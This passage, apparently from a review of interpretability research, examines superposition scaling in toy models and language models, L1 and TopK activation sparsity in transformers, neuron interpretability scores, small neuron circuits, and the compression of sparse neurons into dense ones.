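Unlike the L2 penalties described earlier, this one produces zeros. The output depends on s², so the penalty is linear in the feature's strength, like an L1 penalty. Rescaling can't avoid the penalty either, because the same matrix produces and decodes the hidden vector. The exact threshold wouldn't apply to the networks of Liu and colleagues, whose optimiser applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

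### Why the error falls as one over the width

In the strong regime, the loss comes from overlaps (inner products) between feature vectors. For two random unit vectors in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 1/m. To see why, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the overlap equal to the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square is 1/m on average. The mean squared overlap is 0.001 at m = 1,000 and 0.0005 at m = 2,000. A mean square of 0.001 corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.03.

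Training can make the vectors overlap less than random vectors would, but only slightly less if there are far more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the lower limit on the mean squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions as (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 10,240 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.0009.

Each overlap is small, but the errors add up across thousands of features. If one of 10,240 features is active with value 1, every absent feature reads about 0.03 too high or too low, for a total squared error of about 10. A bias of −0.1, roughly three times the typical overlap, removes nearly all of this error but lowers the active feature's reading by 0.1, which adds a squared error of 0.01. With four times the width, overlaps are half as large, so a bias of −0.05 is enough and the active feature's squared error falls to 0.0025. The remaining error is therefore still proportional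 to 1/m, where m is the width.

The trained networks behaved much as this predicts. Liu and colleagues used 10,240 features and widths m from 8 to 1,024, and fitted the loss as proportional to 1/mᵃ. The exponent a was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

The rule changes when frequencies fall steeply. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, roughly the m²/2 most common features had small overlaps and the others had larger ones. When α was above about 1.5, the exponent rose to about 2(α − 1), probably because the rarer features then dominated the loss. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments but did not derive it.

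### Where feature frequencies matter

In the weak regime, the loss is about 4/3 times the sum of the probabilities of the features that the network leaves out. This sum is proportional to 1/m^(α−1) if the network represents exactly the m most common features, α is above 1, and n is much larger than m. The table shows how much the loss falls when the width doubles, based on this formula for the weak regime and the observed pattern for the strong regime.

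| α | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

In the weak regime, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

Guo and colleagues found that a network can drop features simply because it is too narrow. They used 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time. Wide networks represented every feature, while narrow ones dropped some even though all were equally useful. The width at which this changed was roughly proportional to E ln(n/E), which is 265 here, where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Widening the network reduced the loss only slowly below that width, but above it the loss fell approximately in inverse proportion to the width.

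Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so features still overlapped even though the networks dropped some. When features are independent and rare, adding a feature opposite to an existing one always lowers the reconstruction loss, so an arrangement without overlap would not minimise that loss. Liu and colleagues came close to such an arrangement only by using weight decay.

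### Tests on open language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the token's row in the final matrix as its vector. After scaling every row to length 1, they averaged the squared inner products of all pairs of rows. The averages were roughly 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Since no row had length zero and the vocabulary was much larger than the width, they concluded that the models were in the strong regime.

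They also measured each model's cross-entropy loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/mᵃ + constant

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant is needed because no model can predict text perfectly, however wide it is. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

The Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for how loss falls with model size and training data, implies a similar exponent for width, 0.88 ± 0.06. This is the product of two exponents. The size-dependent part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grew with width to the power 2.52.

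The overlap measurement is weak evidence that training produced this geometry. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained final matrix would give much the same result. The loss exponent is more informative, but the wider models generally had more layers too, so width may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the effects of width and depth by fitting one term proportional to 1/width and another proportional to 1/depth. The formula fits the Chinchilla models well. They consider the Pythia results for width and depth less conclusive because that family covers a limited range of sizes. Their main fits set the exponents in advance, although they report that fits with free exponents also work well. Shi and colleagues point out that even a good match in the final matrix doesn't show what causes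 the loss to fall in the rest of the network.

### Storing a feature and reading it

The scaling results concern average error, while the earlier result of Garg and colleagues covers every feature on every input. In that result, the required width grows roughly with k² when at most k features are active. It applies only when each feature is read with a single inner product, and other ways of reading can do better. In the earlier example with two features in one dimension, the ReLU outputs were almost always right when p was small. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear reading of the same number explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A layer can therefore store features linearly, as a sum of directions, without making them linearly readable.

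If the decoder can use any method, a width of about k ln(n/k) is enough. One such method finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce h. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers the original feature values exactly. If the decoder reads features with inner products, the full formula for the width is about k² ln n, and Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions can do much better. For a million features with 10 active at once, the two formulas give about 115 and 1,400 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. With 20 active, they give about 220 and 5,500.

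The required width grows with the square of k, the maximum number of active features, because the reading has to work even when all the interference in an inner product has the same sign. To keep the total error below ε in that case, each overlap has to be smaller than about ε/k. Overlaps are typically about 1/√m in a layer of width m, so m must be at least about k²/ε². On average, positive and negative interference partly cancel, and the mean squared error is only about k/m. With m = 1,000 and 10 active features of value 1, the typical error is about 0.1, but it would be about 0.3 if ten typical overlaps had the same sign. A layer may therefore be wide enough for most texts and still fail on some.

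Linear reading matters because each neuron in the next layer takes an inner product before applying its nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to the reading does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold.

They also show that overlapping directions need not interfere if the reading vectors differ from the feature directions. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. If we read "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75), the dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", so "happy" doesn't interfere. A penalty on the overlap between feature directions would discourage this harmless arrangement. The toy model can't use it because it writes and reads features with the same matrix. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can remove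 all interference.

Computing new features takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks of width m that detect when two given features are both active. If an architecture with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision must handle any list of such pairs, the list can't be longer than about m²/ln m. A layer of the same width can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m.

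### What less overlap costs

An objective that prevents overlap makes features easier to read, but it limits the layer to m features. The formulas of Guo and colleagues give a rough idea of how much error this limit adds. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common features, 10 active at a time, and 1,000 dimensions. The squared values of the active features add up to about 13 per input. If 1,000 features each get their own dimension and the network drops the rest, the total squared error is about 12 per input. If all the features overlap, it is about 0.5.

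Dropping features loses less when a few features are much more common than the rest. With 10,240 features and α = 1.2, the 1,000 most common ones make up about 90% of all occurrences, so dropping the others loses about 10%. But the missing features are the rarest ones, and some of them could matter a lot in the few texts where they occur. A researcher studying the layer would find only clear features and might not notice that any were missing.

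A wider layer can hold more features without overlap, though later compression into a narrower layer can make them overlap again. Liu and colleagues instead suggest encouraging overlap, or superposition, so that smaller models can match larger ones. They point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1 and trains faster than usual. They compare this constraint to their negative weight decay, but they did not test whether greater overlap causes the faster training.

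The toy model is better evidence that this trade-off exists than of how large it is. Comparing p with p² requires only that features are rare and independent and that the reading is nonlinear. But features of real text are often correlated, and Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which overlapping features help reconstruct each other. The toy model also reproduces its input instead of predicting the next token, and it has no attention or MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings would apply to real networks.

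Evidence from language models is limited. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. When the width was below a critical value proportional to E ln(n/E), the loss plateaued at a level that Sarkar and Deka attributed to missing features. This result fits the idea that a narrow model has to leave features out, but the experiment didn't test whether an objective that discourages overlap would have the same effect.

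The role of weight decay in language models is even less certain. The open models appear to be in the strong regime without any negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may be one reason, because a model can make an unlikely token less probable by giving it a vector that overlaps negatively with others. They did not train language models with different amounts of weight decay, so it is unknown whether more weight decay would make features overlap less, as it does in the toy model.

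## An L1 penalty on feed-forward activations at up to two billion parameters

Researchers have tested an L1 penalty on neuron activations in language models more directly than they have tested weight decay. They trained models with up to two billion parameters under the penalty and counted the active neurons. To judge the penalty's effect, we need to know how sparse models become without it.

### Sparsity without a penalty

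In *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million words of English Wikipedia with only a cross-entropy loss. They measured the sparsity of a vector by the ratio of its L2 norm to its L1 norm, which is 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 1/√n when all n entries have equal magnitude. This ratio measures how concentrated the activations are, not how many are zero.

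Words that occurred more often in the training text produced more concentrated activations in the network's lower layers. They also produced more concentrated gradients when they were the prediction targets. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the network first learns to represent the input and later discards details that do not help prediction, which would leave fewer units active for familiar words. They did not test this explanation directly.

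Transformers with ReLU produce activations of exactly zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied T5-Base, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Before training, about half of its neurons were active on each token, because random weights give positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in each block. Layer averages ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

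In the first layer of a pretrained T5, about 93.5% of neurons were active on less than a tenth of the tokens, and every neuron was active at least occasionally. These averages therefore did not come from a few neurons that were always on and many that were always off. Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. When Li and colleagues widened the MLP, this percentage fell but the number of active neurons rose.

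To find the cause, they trained image models on data with little or nothing to learn. When the labels were random, or the images were made of random pixels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. In another experiment, every image and label was random and none appeared twice, so the model couldn't memorise them either. The share in the middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below the half that were active at initialisation. The data therefore affect how sparse a model becomes but don't fully explain why it becomes sparse.

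Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training process itself. Suppose the last layer adds up outgoing vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by its neuron's activation aⱼ, and the loss is half the squared distance between this sum and a target y. The slope of the loss with respect to activation aᵢ is

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ − ⟨vᵢ, y⟩

At the start of training, the outgoing vectors are random and unrelated to each other or to the target, so the last two terms average zero. The first term is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent tends to reduce that neuron's activation. An untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output, and a smaller random vector adds less error on average. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy.

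This argument explains the direction of the first training steps, but not why the active share settles near 3%. It no longer applies once the outgoing vectors have learned something about the targets. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* argues that earlier explanations rely on assumptions that fail for deep models trained for many steps. It instead links sparsity to the flatness of the loss, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly.

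Most later models lost this sparsity because they replaced ReLU with smoother functions. According to *Spark Transformer* (2025), attempts to restore sparsity often made models worse, added parameters or complicated training.

### Adding the penalty

In March 2026, Cetin and colleagues, who work at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried a simple recipe. They kept the gated MLP of recent language models, used ReLU for the gate, and added an L1 penalty. For an input vector x, the block computes

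g = ReLU(xW₁)

u = xW₂

h = g ⊙ u

output = hW₃

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate g determines which neurons are active, and u determines the sign and part of the size of their activations. For example, if xW₁ is (2, −1, 0.5) and xW₂ is (3, 4, −2), then g is (2, 0, 0.5) and h is (6, 0, −1). The second neuron is off however large its entry in u is.

The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ · (average of |h|)

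with the average taken over all neurons, tokens and layers. Because the penalty is an average, λ can look very small, and its values aren't comparable with those in studies that add up the activations.

In a gated layer, |h| = g|u|, so the penalty pushes an active gate down with a strength proportional to |u|. In the example, it pushes the first neuron's gate down 1.5 times as strongly as the third's.

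### How far sparsity can go

Cetin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens of web text at eight penalty strengths, from zero to 10⁻⁴. Each of its 28 blocks has 5,632 neurons. Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons per block (about 16%) were active on each token. At λ = 2×10⁻⁵, the strength they recommend, the average was 29 (about 0.5%), and at the highest strength it was less than one.

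The rescaling loophole can't explain this 31-fold fall, because rescaling leaves the number of active neurons unchanged.

Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks of reasoning and common sense was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% at the recommended strength. Cetin and colleagues saw some degradation once fewer than 0.5% of neurons were active, so their recommended setting is close to the point where degradation begins. At λ = 3×10⁻⁵, accuracy fell by 1.5 points to 44.8% in their detailed results, although they describe the drop as essentially zero up to that strength. A version of the model without gates lost 1.9 points at the same strength. A modest increase above the recommended value therefore seems to reduce accuracy meaningfully.

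Even the recommended penalty may make the model slightly worse. Cross-entropy rose from 2.255 to 2.297, which raises perplexity from about 9.5 to 9.9. Cross-entropy averages over every predicted token, so it can reveal a small decline that a few multiple-choice tests miss. Switching from SiLU to ReLU also reduced performance slightly. The same model with SiLU and no penalty had a cross-entropy of 2.240 and an accuracy of 47.1%.

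### Results at four sizes

Cetin and colleagues then trained models of four sizes with and without the recommended penalty. The table shows the models' accuracy and the changes in speed and energy use from combining the penalty with software that exploits the zeros.

| Parameters | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Inference speed | Energy per token | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
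| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

Average accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points, though individual benchmarks varied more, in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, all the models scored between 18% and 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so it provides little evidence about the penalty's effect. The benchmarks also weren't designed to test rare knowledge, which a model might lose without much effect on its average score.

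The average number of active neurons per block fell from 39 in the smallest of the four models to 24 in the largest. All four had equally wide blocks but differed in depth and in the amount of training text. Because the smallest had 8 layers and the largest 38, the total number of active neurons per token still rose, from about 310 to about 910.

The fall per layer is more surprising because the penalty was effectively weaker in the deeper model. The formula averages over layers, so each activation in a 38-layer model contributes about a fifth as much to the loss as one in an 8-layer model. A possible reason for the fall is that a deeper model can spread its computation over more layers, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of depth from that of training length.

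GPUs are built for dense matrix multiplication and usually gain little from scattered zeros. Cetin and colleagues wrote code that packs the nonzero gate values together and skips the calculations for inactive neurons. The speedup is still much smaller than the sparsity might suggest, because the model must compute the whole gate to determine which neurons are active, and attention takes as long as before. Part of the largest model's training speedup came from memory savings that allowed it to process more text at once.

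The dead neurons described earlier, over 30% of the total in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, account for little of its sparsity. Leaving out 30% of the neurons raises the share that are active only from 0.5% to 0.7%.

### Which tokens activate the most neurons

The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens around the average of 29. In most layers, the highest count for a single token was over ten times the average. Even under the strongest penalty, when the average was below one, a few tokens activated several hundred neurons.

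Cetin and colleagues examined where these neurons were active across about a million tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Among common tokens, those with the fewest active neurons included "doi", "nlm" and "gov", which are parts of web links, and "doesn" and "couldn", which almost always come before an apostrophe. The tokens with the most active neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring".

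This pattern may arise because training keeps an activation only if it improves predictions by more than its penalty. After "doesn", the next token is nearly certain, so further computation can't improve the prediction much. More tokens could plausibly follow "Vermont", and the word may also matter many tokens later, so some of the neurons active on it could hold pre-cached features.

The evidence for this explanation is a short list of tokens. A stronger test would compare the number of active neurons on each token with the loss on the next token and on later ones. Another useful test would delete the extra neurons on tokens such as "Vermont" and measure which predictions become worse.

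The first tokens of a passage also activated far more neurons than later ones, and the number fell steeply as the passage went on. Early tokens have little or no preceding text for attention to draw on, so the model may rely more on what its MLPs store.

The first two layers were the least active. Activity then rose to a peak around layer 6 and fell in the second half of the network. Cetin and colleagues connect this peak to earlier evidence that much knowledge retrieval and reasoning happens in the early-middle layers. But without a penalty, the peak was around layer 13, and under the strongest penalty there were two peaks, one near the second layer and one in the last. The location of the most active layers therefore depends partly on the training objective.

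A layer with so few active neurons can still carry a lot of information through which neurons are active. There are about 2²⁵⁸ ways to choose 29 neurons out of 5,632, so this choice could in principle carry up to about 258 bits, though a real model would use far fewer of these combinations.

### Harder questions and sparser hidden states

Cetin and colleagues found more active neurons on tokens that carry more information. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found what seems to be the opposite pattern in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, where hidden states became sparser when the task was harder. They measured the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models trained without a sparsity penalty.

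Their main measure is Top-k Energy, the share of the vector's squared length that comes from its largest k% of entries:

Top-k Energy = (sum of h² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of h² over all entries)

A higher value means a more concentrated vector. The measure rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, the number of wrong answers added to multiple-choice questions, and the length of the context. It also rose when the prompt contradicted facts the model had learned.

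Difficulty and sparsity are strongly correlated in averages but only weakly across individual problems. On MATH-500, a set of problems in five levels of difficulty, the correlation between level and sparsity was above 0.89 in absolute value for every measure of sparsity. Across individual problems in a larger set, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was only 0.13 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 1.5 billion, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative.

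Jin and colleagues argue that models develop dense representations of familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones with fewer dimensions. To test this, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on artificial facts linked by logical rules. On training examples, Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 while the model learned the basic structure, then fell to 0.278 as training continued. Midway through training, the measure was 0.300 for facts the model had seen and 0.306 for the hardest new ones. Smaller models showed almost no difference.

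This fits their account, but the difference is small. In their mathematical explanation, weight decay causes the early rise in sparsity. However, they trained these transformers without weight decay, so something else must have caused the rise there.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cetin and colleagues count active neurons inside the MLPs, where ReLU produces exact zeros. Jin and colleagues measure how unevenly magnitude is distributed across the entries of the residual stream. Those entries are almost never zero, and the stream's axes need not be meaningful.

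These measures can even move in opposite directions on the same vector:

| Vector | Active entries | Share of squared length in the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 25% |
| (10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 95% |

The vector with more active entries is far more concentrated. In a transformer, a few very large entries in the residual stream could likewise raise Top-k Energy even if the MLPs were using more neurons.

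The studies also mean different things by "difficulty". A token such as "Vermont" can be informative in an easy passage, and a hard mathematics problem can end in the same routine instruction as an easy one. Cetin and colleagues average over all layers and many kinds of token, while Jin and colleagues focus on the point where the model is about to answer. A hard question could activate many neurons while the model reads it and still end in a concentrated final state. Neither study measured both the number of active neurons and the concentration of the final state in the same model.

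### Are the sparse neurons easier to understand?

Cetin and colleagues aimed to make models faster and more efficient, and did not test whether the penalty made neurons easier to interpret. They report how many neurons each kind of token activates, but not what any particular neuron responds to.

The penalty leaves fewer active neurons to examine for each token. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average token activates about 800 neurons across all layers, compared with about 25,500 without the penalty. But a neuron that is active on 0.5% of tokens is still active about 5,000 times in a million tokens, so it could respond to many unrelated meanings.

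As in the small autoencoder described earlier, the L1 term doesn't directly discourage features that never occur together from sharing a neuron. Dead neurons could make sharing more likely, because they leave fewer neurons to represent the same features. Researchers could test this by scoring neurons from the same model at each penalty strength, as they have done for models that use TopK.

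## Language models that keep only their largest activations

TopK sets the number of active neurons in advance, whereas under an L1 penalty the number depends on training. Two groups have trained language models with TopK and then examined what individual activations mean. In June 2025, Takahashi and colleagues applied it to the residual stream. In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues applied it to the MLP neurons of a model they call the Sparse Transformer. Both wanted activations that people could interpret without first training a sparse autoencoder.

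### Limiting the residual stream

In a TopK language model, every layer except the last two ends by keeping the 64 largest entries of the residual stream and setting the rest to zero. This keeps about 6% of the entries in a 1,024-entry stream and about 3% in a 2,048-entry stream.

Keeping only the largest activations gives the residual stream's axes a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would change which entries are largest, and so change the model's behavior. Every layer also uses the same set of entries, so researchers can follow one entry through the network and through training.

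Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The largest had roughly a billion parameters. The table shows the 24-layer models.

| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| TopK, width 1,024 | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Dense, width 2,048 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
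| TopK, width 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

Doubling the width roughly offsets the increase in perplexity from TopK, since the wide TopK model matches the narrow dense one, but it doesn't restore the benchmark scores. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag consists of passages to be continued. Both generally offer four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy as largely on par with the dense models. That is fair for benchmarks on which the dense models were also close to guessing, but not for ARC-Easy, where accuracy fell by half at width 2,048. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose at that width, from 11.7 to 22.0.

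The small number of active entries doesn't seem to cause most of the damage. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity was 14.67 without TopK, 15.81 with 512 entries kept, 16.13 with 64 and 18.75 with 8. Keeping half of the entries already caused most of the increase seen at 64, possibly because TopK erases part of the running total after every layer, which never happens in an ordinary residual stream. If the model applies a ReLU at the same point, the stream also loses its negative values.

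The last layers were particularly sensitive to TopK. Applying it to all eight layers gave a perplexity of 19.40, compared with 16.13 when the last two stayed dense. Extra width helped up to 4,096 entries, where perplexity reached 10.16, but 8,192 entries gave no further improvement. The benchmark accuracies from these experiments are less reliable because several settings have identical results on all six tests, probably through a copying error.

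### Reading and steering single entries

Takahashi and colleagues measured how selective each entry was by averaging its activation on each token in the vocabulary and calculating the entropy of those averages. A low entropy means that a few tokens account for most of the activation. The entropy was between 6 and 7 in the 24-layer TopK models and about 9.4 in the early layers of the dense models. An entry that responded equally to 665 tokens would have an entropy of 6.5, and one that responded equally to 12,000 would have an entropy of 9.4.

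Some of this difference follows from sparsity, because an entry that is usually zero responds to fewer tokens. A second measure, semantic entropy, was meant to show whether the tokens that activate an entry are related in meaning. It measures how varied the similarities between their embeddings are. TopK lowered it from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. But tokens that were all equally unrelated would also have low semantic entropy, so the drop is weak evidence that each entry has one meaning.

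Steering gives more direct evidence about what an entry does. Takahashi and colleagues chose entries with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added a constant to one entry at every token while the model continued "Once upon a time". Increasing an entry labelled "work" produced a story about a power plant and a challenging project. Increasing one labelled "science" produced a story about scientists, and increasing one labelled "number" produced little except number words.

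These examples show that a single entry can change the topic of the text, but the paper gives only a few chosen examples and no success rate, so it's unclear how often this works. The steered text was also often poor. The power plant story repeated the same phrase several times, and the number text wasn't written in sentences.

A fixed set of axes also makes it possible to track the same entry across layers and over training. During the first thousand or so training steps, the "work" entry responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers. By the end of training, it did so in nearly all layers. This tracking is hard with separately trained sparse autoencoders, since they may learn different features for each layer and checkpoint.

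### Limiting the neurons instead

The Sparse Transformer leaves the residual stream dense and applies TopK inside each MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Each neuron has one vector of incoming weights, which determines when it is active, and one vector of outgoing weights, which it adds to the residual stream. With K = 8, the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight outgoing vectors.

Each model has 5 layers and a residual stream of 256 entries. Korznikov and colleagues set the width multiplier M, the number of neurons per stream entry, to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. For each width they set K to 8, 16, 32 or 64, or left it unlimited, which gave 35 models. They trained every model on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, with the same random seed and data order. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that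 were almost never active.

Most of the later tests use the model with M = 32 and K = 8. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most 0.1% are active on any token. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead. Doubling the width again at the same K raised that share to 22.9%, so the researchers didn't choose the widest model.

The validation loss L approximately followed a power law:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

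Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. Making the layer w times wider divides the loss by w^0.038. The two effects cancel when

w = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

so a layer that is 2.3 times as wide can keep an eighth as many activations at the same loss. This figure is approximate. The ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents give values from 1.9 to 3.0. For the main model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.441, while the measured loss was 1.466. Closing that gap would take a change in width of about 1.6 times.

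The figure also applies only to tightening a limit that is already strict. A dense model with M = 4 reached about the same loss as the main sparse model with M = 32, so going from no limit to K = 8 took eight times the width and eight times as many MLP weights.

### How readable the neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 random neurons from each of four models with the detection test described earlier, in which guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

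| Model | Width multiplier M | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, K = 8 | 32 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 32 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 4 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The sparse model scored 0.26 higher than the dense model with the same loss. Increasing the width from M = 4 to M = 32 raised the dense model's score by 0.06. Adding TopK without changing the width raised it by the remaining 0.20, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

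Like the SoLU ratings, the test provides less evidence about weak activations, because active passages were chosen in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron. Only some of the Sparse Transformer's neurons keep their meaning when they are weakly active. Korznikov and colleagues published passages for 20 random neurons at full, half and a tenth of their maximum activation. One neuron in the last layer responds to "made sure", usually near the end of a story, and mostly still does at a tenth of its maximum. A neuron in the fourth layer responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before:". At a tenth of its maximum, it responds to words such as "that", "it" and "in" in passages with no obvious connection to surprise.

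A high interpretability score also doesn't prove that training found meaningful units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. Unlike autoencoder features, sparse Transformer neurons are part of the model's computation, so researchers can remove them and see what changes.

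### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

The Sparse Transformer predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until the circuit alone preserved at least 95% of it, which took eleven neurons. Some in the first layer responded to the words "for", "something" and "to", others in the first two layers represented hunger and the named character, and later ones made verbs such as "eat" more likely. Forcing the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

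They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons met the 95% standard. These circuits had a median size of 12 neurons and ranged from 3 to 49. The attention layers stayed in place, so the circuits explain only the MLPs' part of the computation.

A circuit can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Keeping only three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing those three still left 91% of it, so other neurons could evidently produce the same word. In six of the 15 successful cases, removing the circuit left more than a fifth of the original probability. Fully explaining those predictions would require more neurons than the median suggests.

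The study doesn't report circuits for a dense model, so it can't show how much TopK reduced circuit size. Dense models can have fairly small circuits too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully accounted for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They used a different task, replaced the other neurons with their average values instead of zero, and measured a difference in output scores, so 200 and 12 are only loosely comparable. Their result still shows that a small circuit alone isn't evidence that a model was trained to be sparse.

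### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

The superposition hypothesis holds that a dense layer simulates a much wider sparse one by storing several features in each neuron. Researchers usually can't test this on a language model because they don't know what the wider layer would contain, but the Sparse Transformer gives them a wide layer to start from.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense student MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the middle layer's MLP, which has 8,192 neurons. Any number of the student's neurons could be active at once. The student's squared error, normalised by the size of the outputs, was about 8%.

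The researchers traced where each sparse neuron's information went by averaging the student's activations over the inputs on which that neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each student neuron. One student neuron combined sparse neurons that predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the word "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

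The second number largely follows from the first. If 8,192 sparse neurons each use 20 of the student's 1,024 neurons, then each student neuron is used by 160 sparse neurons on average. The first number is more informative because it means a sparse neuron's activity went mainly to about 2% of the student's neurons instead of spreading over all of them.

The student's weights also indicate that a polysemantic neuron in the student is partly a blend of the sparse neurons it replaces. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons associated with it, counting strongly associated neurons more heavily. The average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

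They also found that sparse neurons that were often active together shared more of the student's neurons. This would be surprising if confirmed, because features interfere most when they occur together. However, the result is partly a product of the method. If two sparse neurons are always active on the same inputs, the student's average activations are identical for both, so they appear to share neurons even if the student encodes them in separate ones.

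Using features learned from real text, the experiment shows how a shortage of neurons can produce polysemantic ones, but not that all polysemantic neurons arise this way. The student trained only on squared error, so the experiment couldn't test the argument that cross-entropy favours sharing. A dense model trained on stories from the start might also learn different features.

### White-box language models

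An earlier design built sparsity into layers of ordinary width. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, adapted an architecture called CRATE from image classification to text. Its layers come from an objective that a good set of token vectors Z should maximise:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R estimates how many bits it takes to describe all the vectors to a fixed precision. A high R keeps them spread out. Rᶜ is the same estimate after projecting the vectors onto several learned low-dimensional subspaces, so a low Rᶜ means that the vectors are compact within each subspace. The last term is an L0 penalty.

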